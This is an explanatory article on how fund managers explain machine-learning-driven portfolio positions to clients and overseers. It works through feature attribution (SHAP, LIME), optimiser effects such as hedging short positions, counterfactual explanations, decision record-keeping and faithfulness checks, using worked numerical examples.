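# Explaining machine-learning-driven portfolio positions to investors and overseers

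## Who asks for an explanation, and what they want to know

An investment fund pools money from many clients, and a fund manager chooses what to buy with it. In most funds, people use their judgement to make this choice, reading a company's accounts, forming a view of it and arguing for that view. A quantitative (or systematic) fund follows a computed rule. In the older kind, people write the rule themselves, for example "buy the cheapest tenth of shares relative to earnings, and repeat every month". With machine learning, a training procedure produces the rule instead. A researcher supplies historical data, a flexible family of formulas and a target such as next month's return, and the procedure adjusts the numbers inside the formula until its outputs fit the past. For some kinds of model, nobody can put the finished rule into words.

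The manager still has to account for the fund to clients, a risk committee, a board, and regulators. Each asks for "an explanation" but means something different by it.

An imaginary fund can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It buys shares and has returned an average of 11% a year over ten years. Its *benchmark*, the index or reference portfolio against which clients judge it, is a world share index that returned 8% a year. Its *active return* is the difference, 3 percentage points a year. Cash earned 3% a year, so the fund beat cash by 8 points. If the volatility of that excess was 16% a year, the fund's *Sharpe ratio* is 8 divided by 16, or 0.5. A *factor* is a known source of return that many assets share. The standard example is value, because shares that are cheap relative to earnings tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the fund held more cheap shares than the index did, and this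 tilt earned 2 of the 3 points of active return. The remaining point is its *alpha*, the part of the return that its factor exposures do not account for.

That arithmetic uses only returns and holdings, so it would come out the same if a committee, a neural network or a random draw had picked the shares. The difficulty starts with a *black box*, a model whose inputs and outputs anyone with access can see but whose reasons nobody can read from its workings. Such a model might take in 200 numbers about a food company and forecast +0.4% for next month without giving a reason.

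### From data to order

A machine-learning fund reaches a position through a chain of steps, and the forecast is only one of them.

The chain begins with prices, company accounts, analysts' estimates and, increasingly, text. Practitioner briefs from the CFA Institute, the global association of investment professionals, describe language models that extract sentiment and themes from large numbers of documents, so some of the data may already be a model's output. Researchers then turn the data into features, the inputs to the forecasting model, such as a share's return over the past year. The trained model uses these features to forecast each share's return.

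An optimiser turns the forecasts into position sizes. The standard version looks for the set of holdings *w* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

μ′w − (λ/2) w′Σw

Here μ is the list of forecast returns above cash, Σ is a table of how volatile the assets are and how closely they move together, and λ is a number that a person sets to control how strongly the optimiser penalises risk. Real optimisers also subtract trading costs and apply limits, such as no more than 5% in one company.

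This step can turn a positive forecast into a *short* position, a holding that gains if the price falls. Suppose two electricity companies, A and B, each have a volatility of 20% a year, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The model forecasts that A will beat cash by 2% over the year and B by 3%. With λ at 5 and no limits, the formula puts 19% of the fund into B and gives A a short position of about 6%. The fund is short of A because A moves so closely with B that selling it removes much of the risk of owning B. If the fund's rules forbid short positions, A's holding becomes zero and B's becomes 15%. A client who asks why the fund is short of A would learn very little from the reasons behind A's forecast.

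The last step is the order, the trade that moves the fund from its current holding to the new target. Bagattini (2024) noted in slides for a central-bank conference that some brokers and large investors such as pension funds use machine learning at this step too, to split big trades across venues and times so that their own buying moves the price less.

People do most of their work on the chain in advance. They choose the data, the features, the target and the years of history to train on. They also set λ and the limits, and approve the model for use. On an ordinary day they may only watch. Some firms keep a person at the end of the chain with the power to change or block the model's decisions. In a 2024 survey of managers by the consultancy Mercer, reported by Money Management, a fifth of the investment teams that had integrated AI said it proposed decisions that they could override, while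 more than half said it informed decisions without determining them. Other firms divide the money between models and people. BlackRock's MyMap funds are 80% systematic and 20% discretionary, with machine learning introduced selectively, according to Lloyds Bank's *Seven in 10 asset managers now use AI*.

### Models with readable weights, and the others

How much anyone can say about the forecast step depends on the type of model. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a fund forecasts next month's return, in per cent, as 0.3 plus 0.2 times a momentum score plus 0.1 times a cheapness score. A share with a momentum score of 2 and a cheapness score of 1 gets 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8. That sum is the complete reason for the forecast, and the same weights apply to every share on every day. (Even here a reader needs some care. When two features nearly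 duplicate each other, the training data barely determine how the weight divides between them.)

A decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the past-year return is above 12%, and ends in a number. A boosted-tree model trains one small tree, trains a second on the errors left by the first, and continues, often for hundreds of rounds. Its forecast is the sum of all the trees. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. The owner of either model can print every number in it but can't point to "the weight on momentum", because there isn't one. High momentum may raise the forecast for a cheap share and lower it for an expensive one, and the turning point may shift with market volatility. Such interactions are a large part of why managers want these models.

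CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), by Cheryll-Ann Wilson, draws its main technical distinction in the same place. Linear regressions, decision trees and rule-based systems are "ante-hoc", meaning the explanation is built in. Deep networks and boosted trees need "post-hoc" methods, applied after training to estimate what drove an output. The boundary is really one of size and interaction, since a single shallow tree is readable but five hundred added together are not. Two veteran quantitative managers, Cliff Asness and Martin Lueck, have disagreed in public about whether better forecasts justify using the less readable models.

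### How often a model chooses the position

Most asset managers now use AI somewhere, but few say they let it choose what to hold. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 131 managers worldwide. AI was part of at least one investment process in 55% of the firms, and 68% used it for insight and analysis. Only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. (A companion article, Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, puts the share that use AI for decision-making at 6%.) Just 8% reported a measurable improvement in returns.

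European regulators found much the same. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports on a survey that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, ran with national authorities in the third quarter of 2025. The 728 firms that replied, including 277 investment managers, listed 836 uses of AI. Nineteen were for portfolio optimisation, ten for algorithmic trading and three for high-frequency trading, together less than 4% of the total. Nearly half of all the listed uses were still in development or experimentation. Firms described 5% of the uses as running with the human "out of the loop", but that figure covers every kind of use, including chatbots, and is not the share of portfolios managed without human involvement.

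An earlier study, ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds and found 145 funds that told investors they used AI or machine learning to invest. AI appeared to be the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the 145, and those funds held 5% of the group's assets, which works out at well under €1 billion.

These numbers are probably too low for the funds that matter here. The document search mostly covered funds open to the general public and had little on alternative funds, which include hedge funds. ESMA also found that firms largely leave AI out of their documents when it only supports an intermediate step. The survey categories also don't clearly separate analysis from choosing positions. Among the most common established uses in Mercer's survey is signal generation, which is the forecast step of the chain. A manager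 who approves a list of trades ranked by a neural network could fairly tick "insight and analysis" and would still struggle to explain why the network ranked one trade first.

Heavy use does appear to be concentrated in a small number of firms. Morningstar searched its analysts' notes from 2019 to 2026, which cover roughly 3,200 strategies a year, and found meaningful adoption at fewer than 20 firms, most of them long-established quantitative houses. It also noted that quantitative investors have used machine learning for over two decades. The newest survey, *EFAMA survey* (Knab, 2026), reports that 64% of 125 European managers run AI live and that 91% will spend more on it. These figures point to more use but do not settle how much authority the AI has.

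Investors often cannot tell from a prospectus whether AI is a fund's main driver or only helps its manager. ESMA's researchers counted AI as the main driver in a fund that pursues growth "primarily through a proprietary quantitative stock scoring model" that uses AI, but not in one whose manager uses machine learning "to help identify stocks". They conceded that such judgements were partly subjective, because the documents do not always make clear how much a human decides.

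### Four questions under one word

Suppose the fund with the two electricity companies loses 6% in March while its benchmark loses 1%. A newspaper has also noticed the fund's short position in A. Several people now want an explanation.

The client wants to know how much the fund earned, or in this case lost, and where the loss came from. So does the allocator, an institution such as a pension fund or its consultant that chooses outside managers. A satisfying answer is a performance attribution, which divides the result into parts that add up to the total. Of the 5-point shortfall, for example, perhaps 3 points came from the tilt to cheap shares, 1.5 from individual share choices and 0.5 from trading costs. The manager can usually produce most of this breakdown from holdings and prices.

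The risk committee cares more about April. It wants to know what the fund is exposed to now, and how much it would lose if interest rates jumped or cheap shares fell again. It needs a list of exposures showing the size of each, and stress tests that estimate losses in bad scenarios. An allocator wants this too, partly to find out whether several of its managers are making the same bet. Exposures can be calculated from current holdings without examining the model, but they go out of date quickly if the model trades often.

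A portfolio manager asks why the fund holds a particular position before signing off a trade, a client asks when the name is in the news, and a regulator may ask when a trade looks suspicious. The answer has to explain what the forecast was, which features drove it, and what the optimiser did with it. For the short in A, the explanation is mostly about B. Of the four questions, this is the one a black box makes hard to answer, because part of the answer lies inside the model.

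Boards and regulators want to know whether the system is under control, and a regulator's rules may require the firm to have proof. They need evidence about people and procedures: who approved the model and after what tests, which limits bind it, whether changes and overrides are logged, and whether anyone has practised switching it off. A firm can provide good evidence on all of these points even if nobody can interpret its neural network. A firm that uses a two-feature linear model and can explain every position exactly can still have poor control, for example if a data feed breaks in May and nobody notices until August.

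Managers cause confusion when they answer one question with material meant for another. For example, they might give a chart of feature contributions for a single share to a board that asked about control, or a table of factor exposures to a client who wants to know about A.

The CFA Institute report similarly starts from the idea that any demand for explainable AI raises the question "explainable to whom?" It sorts the needs of six groups, and these groups only partly match the four questions.

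| Group in the CFA Institute report | What the group needs, according to the report | Nearest of the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and compliance officers | Traceable documentation, accountability logs, fairness metrics | Is the system under control? |
| Internal auditors | Comparison of the automated system with traditional human logic | Is the system under control? |
| Risk management teams | Scenario analysis and stress tests | What is the fund exposed to? |
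| Data scientists and developers | Help with debugging, tuning, and trading accuracy against interpretability | Is the system under control? |
| Traders and portfolio managers | Fast visual attributions that explain shifts in exposure | What is the fund exposed to, and why this position? |
| Retail consumers and investors | Plain-text reasons about creditworthiness and product suitability | None exactly |

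Nobody in the table asks what the fund earned and from what, which is the first thing most fund clients want to know. Boards and allocators have no separate row. This is probably because the report covers lending and insurance as well as investment, and its picture of the customer comes from lending. In InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable* (2025), Wilson describes customers as people who want to know why a lender turned them down or what influenced a price. A rejected borrower is the subject of the model's decision and can act on an answer such as "with $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan". If the model's decision was about an electricity company, the fund's client can't change that company's features and can only stay invested or leave.

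*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) divides the audience more coarsely, into finance professionals, regulators and the public. It describes the finance professionals as "business users" who must both interpret a model's decisions and defend them. A portfolio manager, for example, receives an explanation from the data scientists and then gives one to the client, so anything the manager misunderstands about the short in A will be passed on to the client with confidence.

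## Explaining why a single position is held

To explain the short position in electricity company A, the portfolio manager must account for both the model's forecast and what the optimiser did with it. This section covers the forecast first because most published methods deal with it, but the optimiser's step often matters more for a position like this one.

### Dividing a forecast among its features

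Suppose a model forecasts a share's return next month from three features: momentum (the share has risen over the past year), value and low volatility (its price moves little). The forecast is 1.4%, and the model's average forecast across all shares is 0.2%, which leaves 1.2 percentage points to explain.

The features may interact, so an analyst first works out what the model would forecast on average given only some of the share's features.

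| Known features | Expected return, % per month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Momentum | 0.6 |
| Value | 0.3 |
| Low volatility | 0.1 |
| Momentum and value | 0.9 |
| Momentum and low volatility | 0.9 |
| Value and low volatility | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.4 |

Momentum gets a credit of 0.4 if it comes first, raising the figure from 0.2 to 0.6, and 1.2 if it comes last, raising the figure from 0.2 to 1.4. Neither order is more correct than the other. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team whose members depend on one another. His method averages what each member adds across every possible order of joining, and three features have six such orders.

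| Order of adding | Momentum | Value | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, value, low volatility | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Momentum, low volatility, value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value, momentum, low volatility | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value, low volatility, momentum | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Low volatility, momentum, value | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Low volatility, value, momentum | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
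| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.77** | **0.27** | **0.17** |

Before rounding, the three averages sum to exactly 1.2. The general formula for the credit φᵢ of feature *i* among *n* features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The number of features in S is |S|, and v(S) is the expected forecast given those features, as in the first table. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. For momentum the formula gives ⅓(0.4) + ⅙(0.6) + ⅙(0.8) + ⅓(1.2), or 0.77.

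Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes the result gets none, and the credits for the sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several existing explanation methods under this rule and named the result SHAP. They showed that for a linear model with independent features, each credit is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

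The low-volatility credit of 0.17 comes entirely from the combination of low volatility with momentum. Taken alone, low volatility lowers the expected return from 0.2 to 0.1, and it subtracts 0.1 in every order where it is added before momentum. A client who sees the credit will probably conclude that the model predicts higher returns for calm shares. It would be better to tell the client, "The model predicts higher returns for shares that have risen steadily, and this is one of them."

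*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes SHAP interaction values, which quantify this by splitting each feature's credit into a main effect and a half-share of each interaction with another feature. Here low volatility has a main effect of −0.13, plus 0.25 from its interaction with momentum and 0.05 from its interaction with value. A chart with one bar per feature would show only the total of 0.17.

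People also read the credit as a slope, assuming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this among claims that have appeared in published applied work. The formula does not support it. Momentum's credit of 0.77 is measured relative to an average share. It does not show how the prediction would change if momentum rose a little further, or that momentum causes returns.

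### Computing the credits for a real model

Three features have eight possible subsets, but 200 features have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, so analysts need a faster method for models with more.

For tree models, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes each feature's credit exactly. Suppose a tree has a single test, forecasting 0.9% if momentum is high and −0.1% otherwise, and 30% of the shares in the training data passed it. When momentum is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by those proportions, which gives 0.3 × 0.9% + 0.7 × (−0.1%) = 0.2%. When momentum is known to be high, it follows one branch and gets 0.9%. In a deeper tree, it tracks all the sets of known features together in one pass down the branches, without listing them. A boosted-tree forecast is a sum of trees, so a feature's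 total credit is the sum of its credits from the separate trees.

The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every new feature. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, sampling-based methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute basic credits and more than three years to compute interaction values. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents an even faster exact algorithm.

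Neural networks have no such structure to exploit, and analysts usually estimate the credits by sampling. Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, set out the procedure for stock-return forecasts:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. For a chosen feature, give the features before it this share's own values. Fill in those after it from a share in the training data.
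3. Run the model twice, once with the chosen feature at this share's value and once with the training share's value, and record the difference.
4. Average over many training shares, then over many random orders.

The estimate has sampling noise, so a second run with a different random seed gives slightly different credits. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many feature orderings. Kernel SHAP, an alternative from Lundberg and Lee, runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It usually needs fewer model runs to reach the same accuracy.

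### What it means not to know a feature

All of these calculations need a rule for filling in the unknown features. The *interventional* version draws their values from other shares regardless of the known features, while the *conditional* version draws them from shares that resemble this one on the known features. The two versions give different credits when features are correlated, as twelve-month and nine-month momentum are.

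A small example shows how much the interventional and conditional versions can differ. A model forecasts 0.2 times the twelve-month score and ignores the nine-month score. Both scores are normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation, and their correlation is 0.8. This share scores 2 on each, so the forecast is 0.4. The interventional version credits all 0.4 to the twelve-month score. Under the conditional version, the nine-month score alone implies a forecast of 0.32, because it predicts a twelve-month score of 1.6. Averaging over the two orders in which the scores can be introduced gives 0.24 to the twelve-month score and 0.16 to the nine-month score, even though the model never uses the latter.

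Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and conditional credits suit different purposes. In one experiment, they trained a model of loan defaults and let applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional credits. In another, they simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional credits identified more of the 40. A loan applicant wants to understand the bank's model, but a biologist is studying cells and doesn't much care which of several correlated genes a particular model picked.

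A client who asks why the fund holds a share is closer to the loan applicant. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose the interventional version for their return forecasts, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it as the default for tables of data. However, it runs the model on shares that could hardly exist, such as one with a very high twelve-month return and a very low nine-month one, and the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. The conditional version avoids such shares but, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out, needs estimates of how the features depend on one another, which are hard to get right.

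The TreeSHAP software that Lundberg and colleagues described in 2019 used a conditional calculation by default and offered the interventional one as an option. A team that never checked the setting could have unknowingly credited features for their correlations with other features.

The credit a share gets for cheapness also depends on the comparison group. A bank's share may get a large credit when compared with all shares but none when compared with other banks, because banks as a group are cheap. Both figures are right, so the manager should state the comparison, for example "cheap compared with the world index" or "cheap compared with other banks".

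### Simpler copies of the model

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the complicated one, then interpret the simple one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME, which imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case. For a share, LIME generates several thousand variations on its features, runs the model on each to get a forecast, and gives more weight to the variations closest to the real share. It then fits a linear formula with a handful of features to those forecasts. Formally, it chooses the formula *g* that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly *g* matches the model *f* near the share, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity.

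LIME gives a local rule, such as "around this share, one more point of momentum adds 0.3 to the forecast". That suits a portfolio manager who expects momentum to change next week. But someone has to choose how large an area around the share the rule should cover, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the share, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's usual settings don't reproduce the Shapley values, so the contributions it assigns to the inputs need not add up to the forecast.

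Even a rough local copy can expose a bad model. In one LIME experiment, a program classified online messages as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In a fund, the equivalent might be a forecast that depends on a company's identification number.

A *global surrogate* imitates the black box everywhere. An analyst trains a shallow tree or a linear formula on the black box's forecasts, rather than on the returns that followed, and reports how closely the copy matches. A copy that reproduces 90% of the variation in forecasts describes the strategy well, but it may still be badly wrong about the one share the client asked about, because a flexible model and a simple one differ most on unusual shares.

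Sometimes the copy can become a model in its own right. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses Shapley values as a first step in turning a neural network into a formula with a few named terms. For Apple shares, the network relied mainly on the most recent return and trading volume. Buying pressure raised the return forecast, while a recent price rise tended to lower it, a pattern traders call short-term reversal. These effects were regular enough for a researcher to write down as a formula.

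### What clients see

Managers who publish explanations of their models mostly show Shapley values, after grouping the features into families that clients already know. A chart with hundreds of separate bars would be unreadable, and because Shapley values are additive, a manager can sum them within a family without changing the total.

*Quant chart* (Hanauer and Hoogteijling, 2023), from the Dutch asset manager Robeco, gives the simplest form of explanation, splitting a forecast that a share will outperform by 4% into 2 points from value, 1 from momentum and 1 from quality. It also plots credits across many shares, which reveals patterns that a bar chart for a single share cannot show. These plots use a boosted-tree model trained on monthly data from 1986 to 2022 for the companies in the MSCI World index. One shows that the forecast rises steeply with distance to default, a measure of how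 far a company is from failing to pay its debts, when a company is near default, but barely changes when it is far from default. Another shows that recent momentum matters more for companies near default.

*The signals beneath the surface*, from the Swiss firm Vontobel, applies a boosted-tree model with more than 200 features to the drug maker Roche and tracks the features' contributions to the forecast over time. At the end of October 2025, features related to growth had the largest effect. Their contribution had changed sharply around the end of July, shortly after Roche reported better growth on 24 July. A client can check that change against Roche's own results, which makes it more useful than an explanation for a single date. The paper also adds up feature contributions across the health-care sector, where growth replaced profitability as the main driver during the year.

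Grouping can hide effects that offset each other. If sales growth has a credit of +0.5 and profit growth −0.4, the growth bar shows +0.1, and the client can't see that the two point in opposite directions. A manager can guard against this by printing the positive and negative parts separately. Neither firm's article states whether the credits are interventional or conditional. More importantly for a client who owns the fund, both explain only the forecast, and a share with a high forecast may still be a small holding or a short one.

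### How a good forecast becomes a short position

Take two other companies, C and D. The model forecasts that C will beat cash by 4% over the next year and D by 1%. Each has a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.8. With no limits or costs, the optimiser's solution is

w = (1/λ) Σ⁻¹μ

where μ holds the forecasts, Σ the risks and correlations, and λ the penalty on risk. For these two shares the weights are proportional to +2.22 and −1.53. With λ at 10, the fund puts 22% of its money into C and holds a short position of 15% in D, which the model expects to go up.

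D tends to move 0.8% for every 1% that C moves, so a 4% forecast for C would imply 3.2% for D. The forecast for D is only 1%, so D is expected to lag by 2.2 points once its link to C is taken out. Selling D is a hedge, like the short in A. The sale lowers expected return by about 0.15 points but cuts the pair's contribution to the fund's volatility from 4.4% to 2.7%.

The features that matter most to the short position in D may belong to C. If C's momentum accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points in its forecast, removing it would leave both companies' forecasts at 1%, and the fund would hold a small long position in D of about 1.4%. In this simple setting, C's momentum is the main reason for the short in D.

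The risk estimates are part of the reason as well. Raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 almost doubles the positions, to 41% and −34%, with no change in either forecast. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, trace this sensitivity to the inverse of Σ in the formula and recommend limits and other adjustments that, in effect, make the optimiser trust its inputs less. These also change positions, often by more than any feature does:

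- **A cap on each company.** With a 5% limit on any holding, C falls from 22% to 5%. There is less of C to hedge, so the short in D shrinks to 1.5%. A 3% limit turns D into a tiny long position.
- **A ban on short positions.** D goes to zero and C to 10%. Here the formula can run backwards to give an *implied return*, the forecast that would justify a given holding. A holding of zero in D implies a forecast of 3.2%. The model's figure was 1%, and the gap of 2.2 points measures how strongly the ban binds.
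- **Trading costs.** Say the fund may hold only C, its ideal holding is 10%, and each trade costs 0.4% of the amount traded. A fund that starts with 8% buys until it has 9% and stops, because the next purchase would cost more than it is worth. A fund that starts with 12% sells down to 11%. The two funds share a model and still end up with different positions.

Trading incurs costs even if the optimiser ignores them. In *Portfolio Construction Matters* (2018), an optimiser that ignored costs traded far too much each day, and including them in the calculation corrected this. When costs are included, part of the explanation for a position may be that the portfolio already held it the day before and changing it would incur costs.

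Once limits and costs apply, the formula no longer gives the position, so analysts have to trace each feature's effect through the whole process. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) does this by strengthening each feature very slightly and calculating how the final stock weights change. Its boosted-tree model and neural network output proposed weights instead of forecasts. The strategy then hedges each proposed weight with a basket of other shares, so the final weight of one share depends on the proposed weights of many. Some short-horizon features had little effect on the proposed weights but caused a lot of trading, and a chart of the model's output would have ranked them as unimportant.

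### What would have to change for the fund to sell

Clients and risk committees often find an explanation easier to use when it names a change that would have altered the model's result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a *counterfactual explanation* as a statement that the model gave one result because certain inputs had certain values, and would have given another if those inputs had differed while everything else stayed the same. Ideally, the change is the smallest that would produce the other result. The method requires the ability to run the model, but no access to its inner workings.

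In the linear model from earlier, which forecasts 0.3 plus 0.2 times momentum plus 0.1 times cheapness, a share with a momentum score of 2 and a cheapness score of 1 has a forecast of 0.8. If the fund sells when the forecast drops below 0.5, momentum has to fall from 2 to 0.5 with cheapness unchanged. But when a share price drops, the share usually also gets cheaper. If every point of lost momentum adds half a point of cheapness, momentum has to fall to zero before the fund sells. The first answer, 0.5, fits the definition but is misleading about how the market behaves. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals. For a fund, at least one of them should describe an event that could happen, such as a 20% price fall or a bad earnings report.

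A change in the forecast may not lead to a sale. In the example without limits, the fund keeps some of C until C's forecast drops below 0.8%. With the 5% cap, the forecast can fall from 4% to about 1.5% before the fund sells any shares. The fund closes its short position in D if D's forecast reaches 3.2%, C's falls to 1.25%, or their correlation drops to 0.25.

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, study how to find such thresholds in large problems. They look for the smallest change in an optimiser's inputs that yields a solution with a desired property. A *weak* counterfactual ensures that at least one of the best solutions has the property, and a *strong* one ensures that all of them do. Both appear too hard to compute at realistic sizes. A *relative* counterfactual requires only a solution that has the property and performs well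 enough against a fixed target, and finding one takes about as long as solving the original problem. Their results cover linear problems, but the portfolio formula has a squared risk term. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) covers problems with whole-number decisions, which arise when a fund must buy in round lots or may hold at most 50 companies.

A less demanding method, which Kurtz and colleagues recommend using as well, is to impose the alternative and measure how far the forecast return falls. Any firm that can rerun its optimiser can do this. If the manager forces the position in D to zero and reruns the optimiser, the fund's forecast return after the penalty for risk falls from 0.37% to 0.20%. The manager can then tell the client that closing the short is possible but, by the model's estimates, would lose nearly half the benefit of the pair.

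### Storing enough to replay the decision

Every method so far assumes that someone can rerun the model with the inputs it had at the time. Questions tend to come months later, after a loss or a letter from a regulator, when the firm has probably retrained the model and the data supplier has revised the figures. A record of only the forecast and the order isn't enough to reproduce the original run.

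| What to store | Why the replay fails without it |
|---|---|
| The data as they stood that day, with the time each item arrived | Companies and suppliers revise figures, so today's database gives different features |
| The code that builds the features, and the full list of shares it covered | A share's rank on momentum depends on every other share in the list |
| The trained model itself, with its training period, target, random seeds and software versions | Retraining on the same data can produce a different model |
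| The forecasts for all shares | The short in D depends on the forecast for C |
| The risk table, the value of λ, the limits, the cost estimates and the previous holdings | Each of these can change a position while every forecast stays the same |
| The optimiser's software version and settings, and which limits were binding | When several solutions are equally good, different software may pick different ones |
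| The orders, the trades completed and any override, with a name, time and reason | The fund may not hold what the optimiser proposed |
| The settings of the explanation: comparison shares, interventional or conditional version, number of random orders, seed | The same forecast yields different credits under different settings |

Small details on this list matter. Hanauer and Hoogteijling converted each feature to a rank between −1 and 1 and filled gaps with the middle value for all shares that month, according to the note under Robeco's chart. If a company had not yet published its accounts, its "profitability" that day was the median of everyone else's. Without the note, an investigator would look for a profit figure that never existed.

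For the last row, Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist. It also covers the exact output being explained, how features are grouped, the size of any sampling error, and the method's known weaknesses, including any tests the firm ran to see whether the explanation can be trusted. Their example for a credit model fits in one paragraph, so the checklist adds little work.

A firm should also save the explanation it produced at the time, if there was one. That explanation is evidence of what the manager knew when signing off the trade, while one produced months later from the same inputs shows only what the manager could have known. Record-keeping rules may set a minimum, but the practical test is to give the stored files for a randomly chosen old position to someone who did not work on it and check whether that person gets the same number.

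## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

Replaying a stored decision exactly will reproduce its explanation, even if that explanation was wrong. "The fund holds this share mainly because of its momentum" is a factual claim about a model, and it can sound right but be false. If the share has risen all year, a portfolio manager has no particular reason to doubt the claim.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, lists the known weaknesses of explanation tools. An explanation may not match the model's actual decision, may change drastically after a small change in the data, and may be plausible but misleading. The paper adds that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Nobody has a set of known correct explanations for a fund's model to compare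 against, so most checks have to be indirect.

### Near-copies of one signal

Most features in a fund's database are closely correlated with others. For example, a twelve-month and an eleven-month momentum score might have a correlation of 0.99. One training run could produce a model that forecasts 0.2 times the twelve-month score, and another run with a different random seed could produce one that forecasts 0.2 times the eleven-month score. For a share that scores 2 on both, each model forecasts 0.4. Interventional SHAP, which fills in unknown features with values from other shares, credits all 0.4 to the twelve-month score in the first model and to the eleven-month score in the second. Each explanation is true to its own model, but a client who saw both would think the fund had changed its strategy.

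*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method of ranking features can avoid this. A ranking that is faithful to the model must put the twelve-month score first for one model and second for the other, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining is false for one of them. The only solution is to leave the ranking incomplete and call the two features tied. Of 77 public datasets in the paper's survey, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

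To fix this, the paper averages the credits over many trained models, which gives stable results and shows ties. This suits a fund that trades on the average forecast of all those models. If the fund trades on only one of them, the averaged explanation describes a combined forecast that the fund doesn't use.

Near-copies also make interventional SHAP run the model more often on shares that could hardly exist. If both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, they differ by more than 0.42 for only 0.3% of real shares. When SHAP keeps this share's twelve-month score of 2 and takes an eleven-month score from another share, the gap exceeds 0.42 about 95% of the time. This is harmless for a linear model, which applies the same formula to such cases, but may not be for a neural network.

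Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, measured the error in feature credits using simulations where they could calculate the correct values. With ten correlated, skewed features and a boosted-tree model, the average error per credit was 1.18 for both Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP. It fell to 0.20 when they modelled how the features depend on one another. They treated the conditional credit, which fills in unknown features from similar cases, as correct. For a manager who deliberately chose the interventional version, part of the 1.18 therefore reflects the different definition of credit rather than an error.

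They also explained a mortgage default model that used 28 features from customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their method and lowered it most under standard Kernel SHAP.

Aas and colleagues recommend adding up the credits within each group before showing them. This removes the arbitrary split between near-copies, but it doesn't solve the problem of artificial cases, since the reversal for the mortgage customer occurred at group level. Treating each group as a single feature from the start helps, because SHAP then always takes both momentum scores from the same share. An analyst can find the remaining problems by computing both interventional and conditional credits and looking for features whose credit changes sign between the two.

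### Methods that disagree

Two methods can also explain the same forecast differently. Suppose the linear model forecasts 0.3 plus 0.2 times momentum plus 0.1 times cheapness, and a share scores 0.1 on momentum and 3 on cheapness, where the average scores are zero. LIME, which fits a simple formula around the share, gives momentum a coefficient of 0.2 and cheapness 0.1. These coefficients measure how steeply the forecast responds to each feature. SHAP gives momentum a credit of 0.02 and cheapness 0.30, which measure how far each feature moved this forecast from the average. Both are correct, but a client report headed "main drivers" would list momentum first if the manager used LIME and cheapness first if the manager used SHAP.

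Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at American technology and financial firms, 21 had often run into disagreement. Almost all ignored differences in how much credit each feature received, since methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

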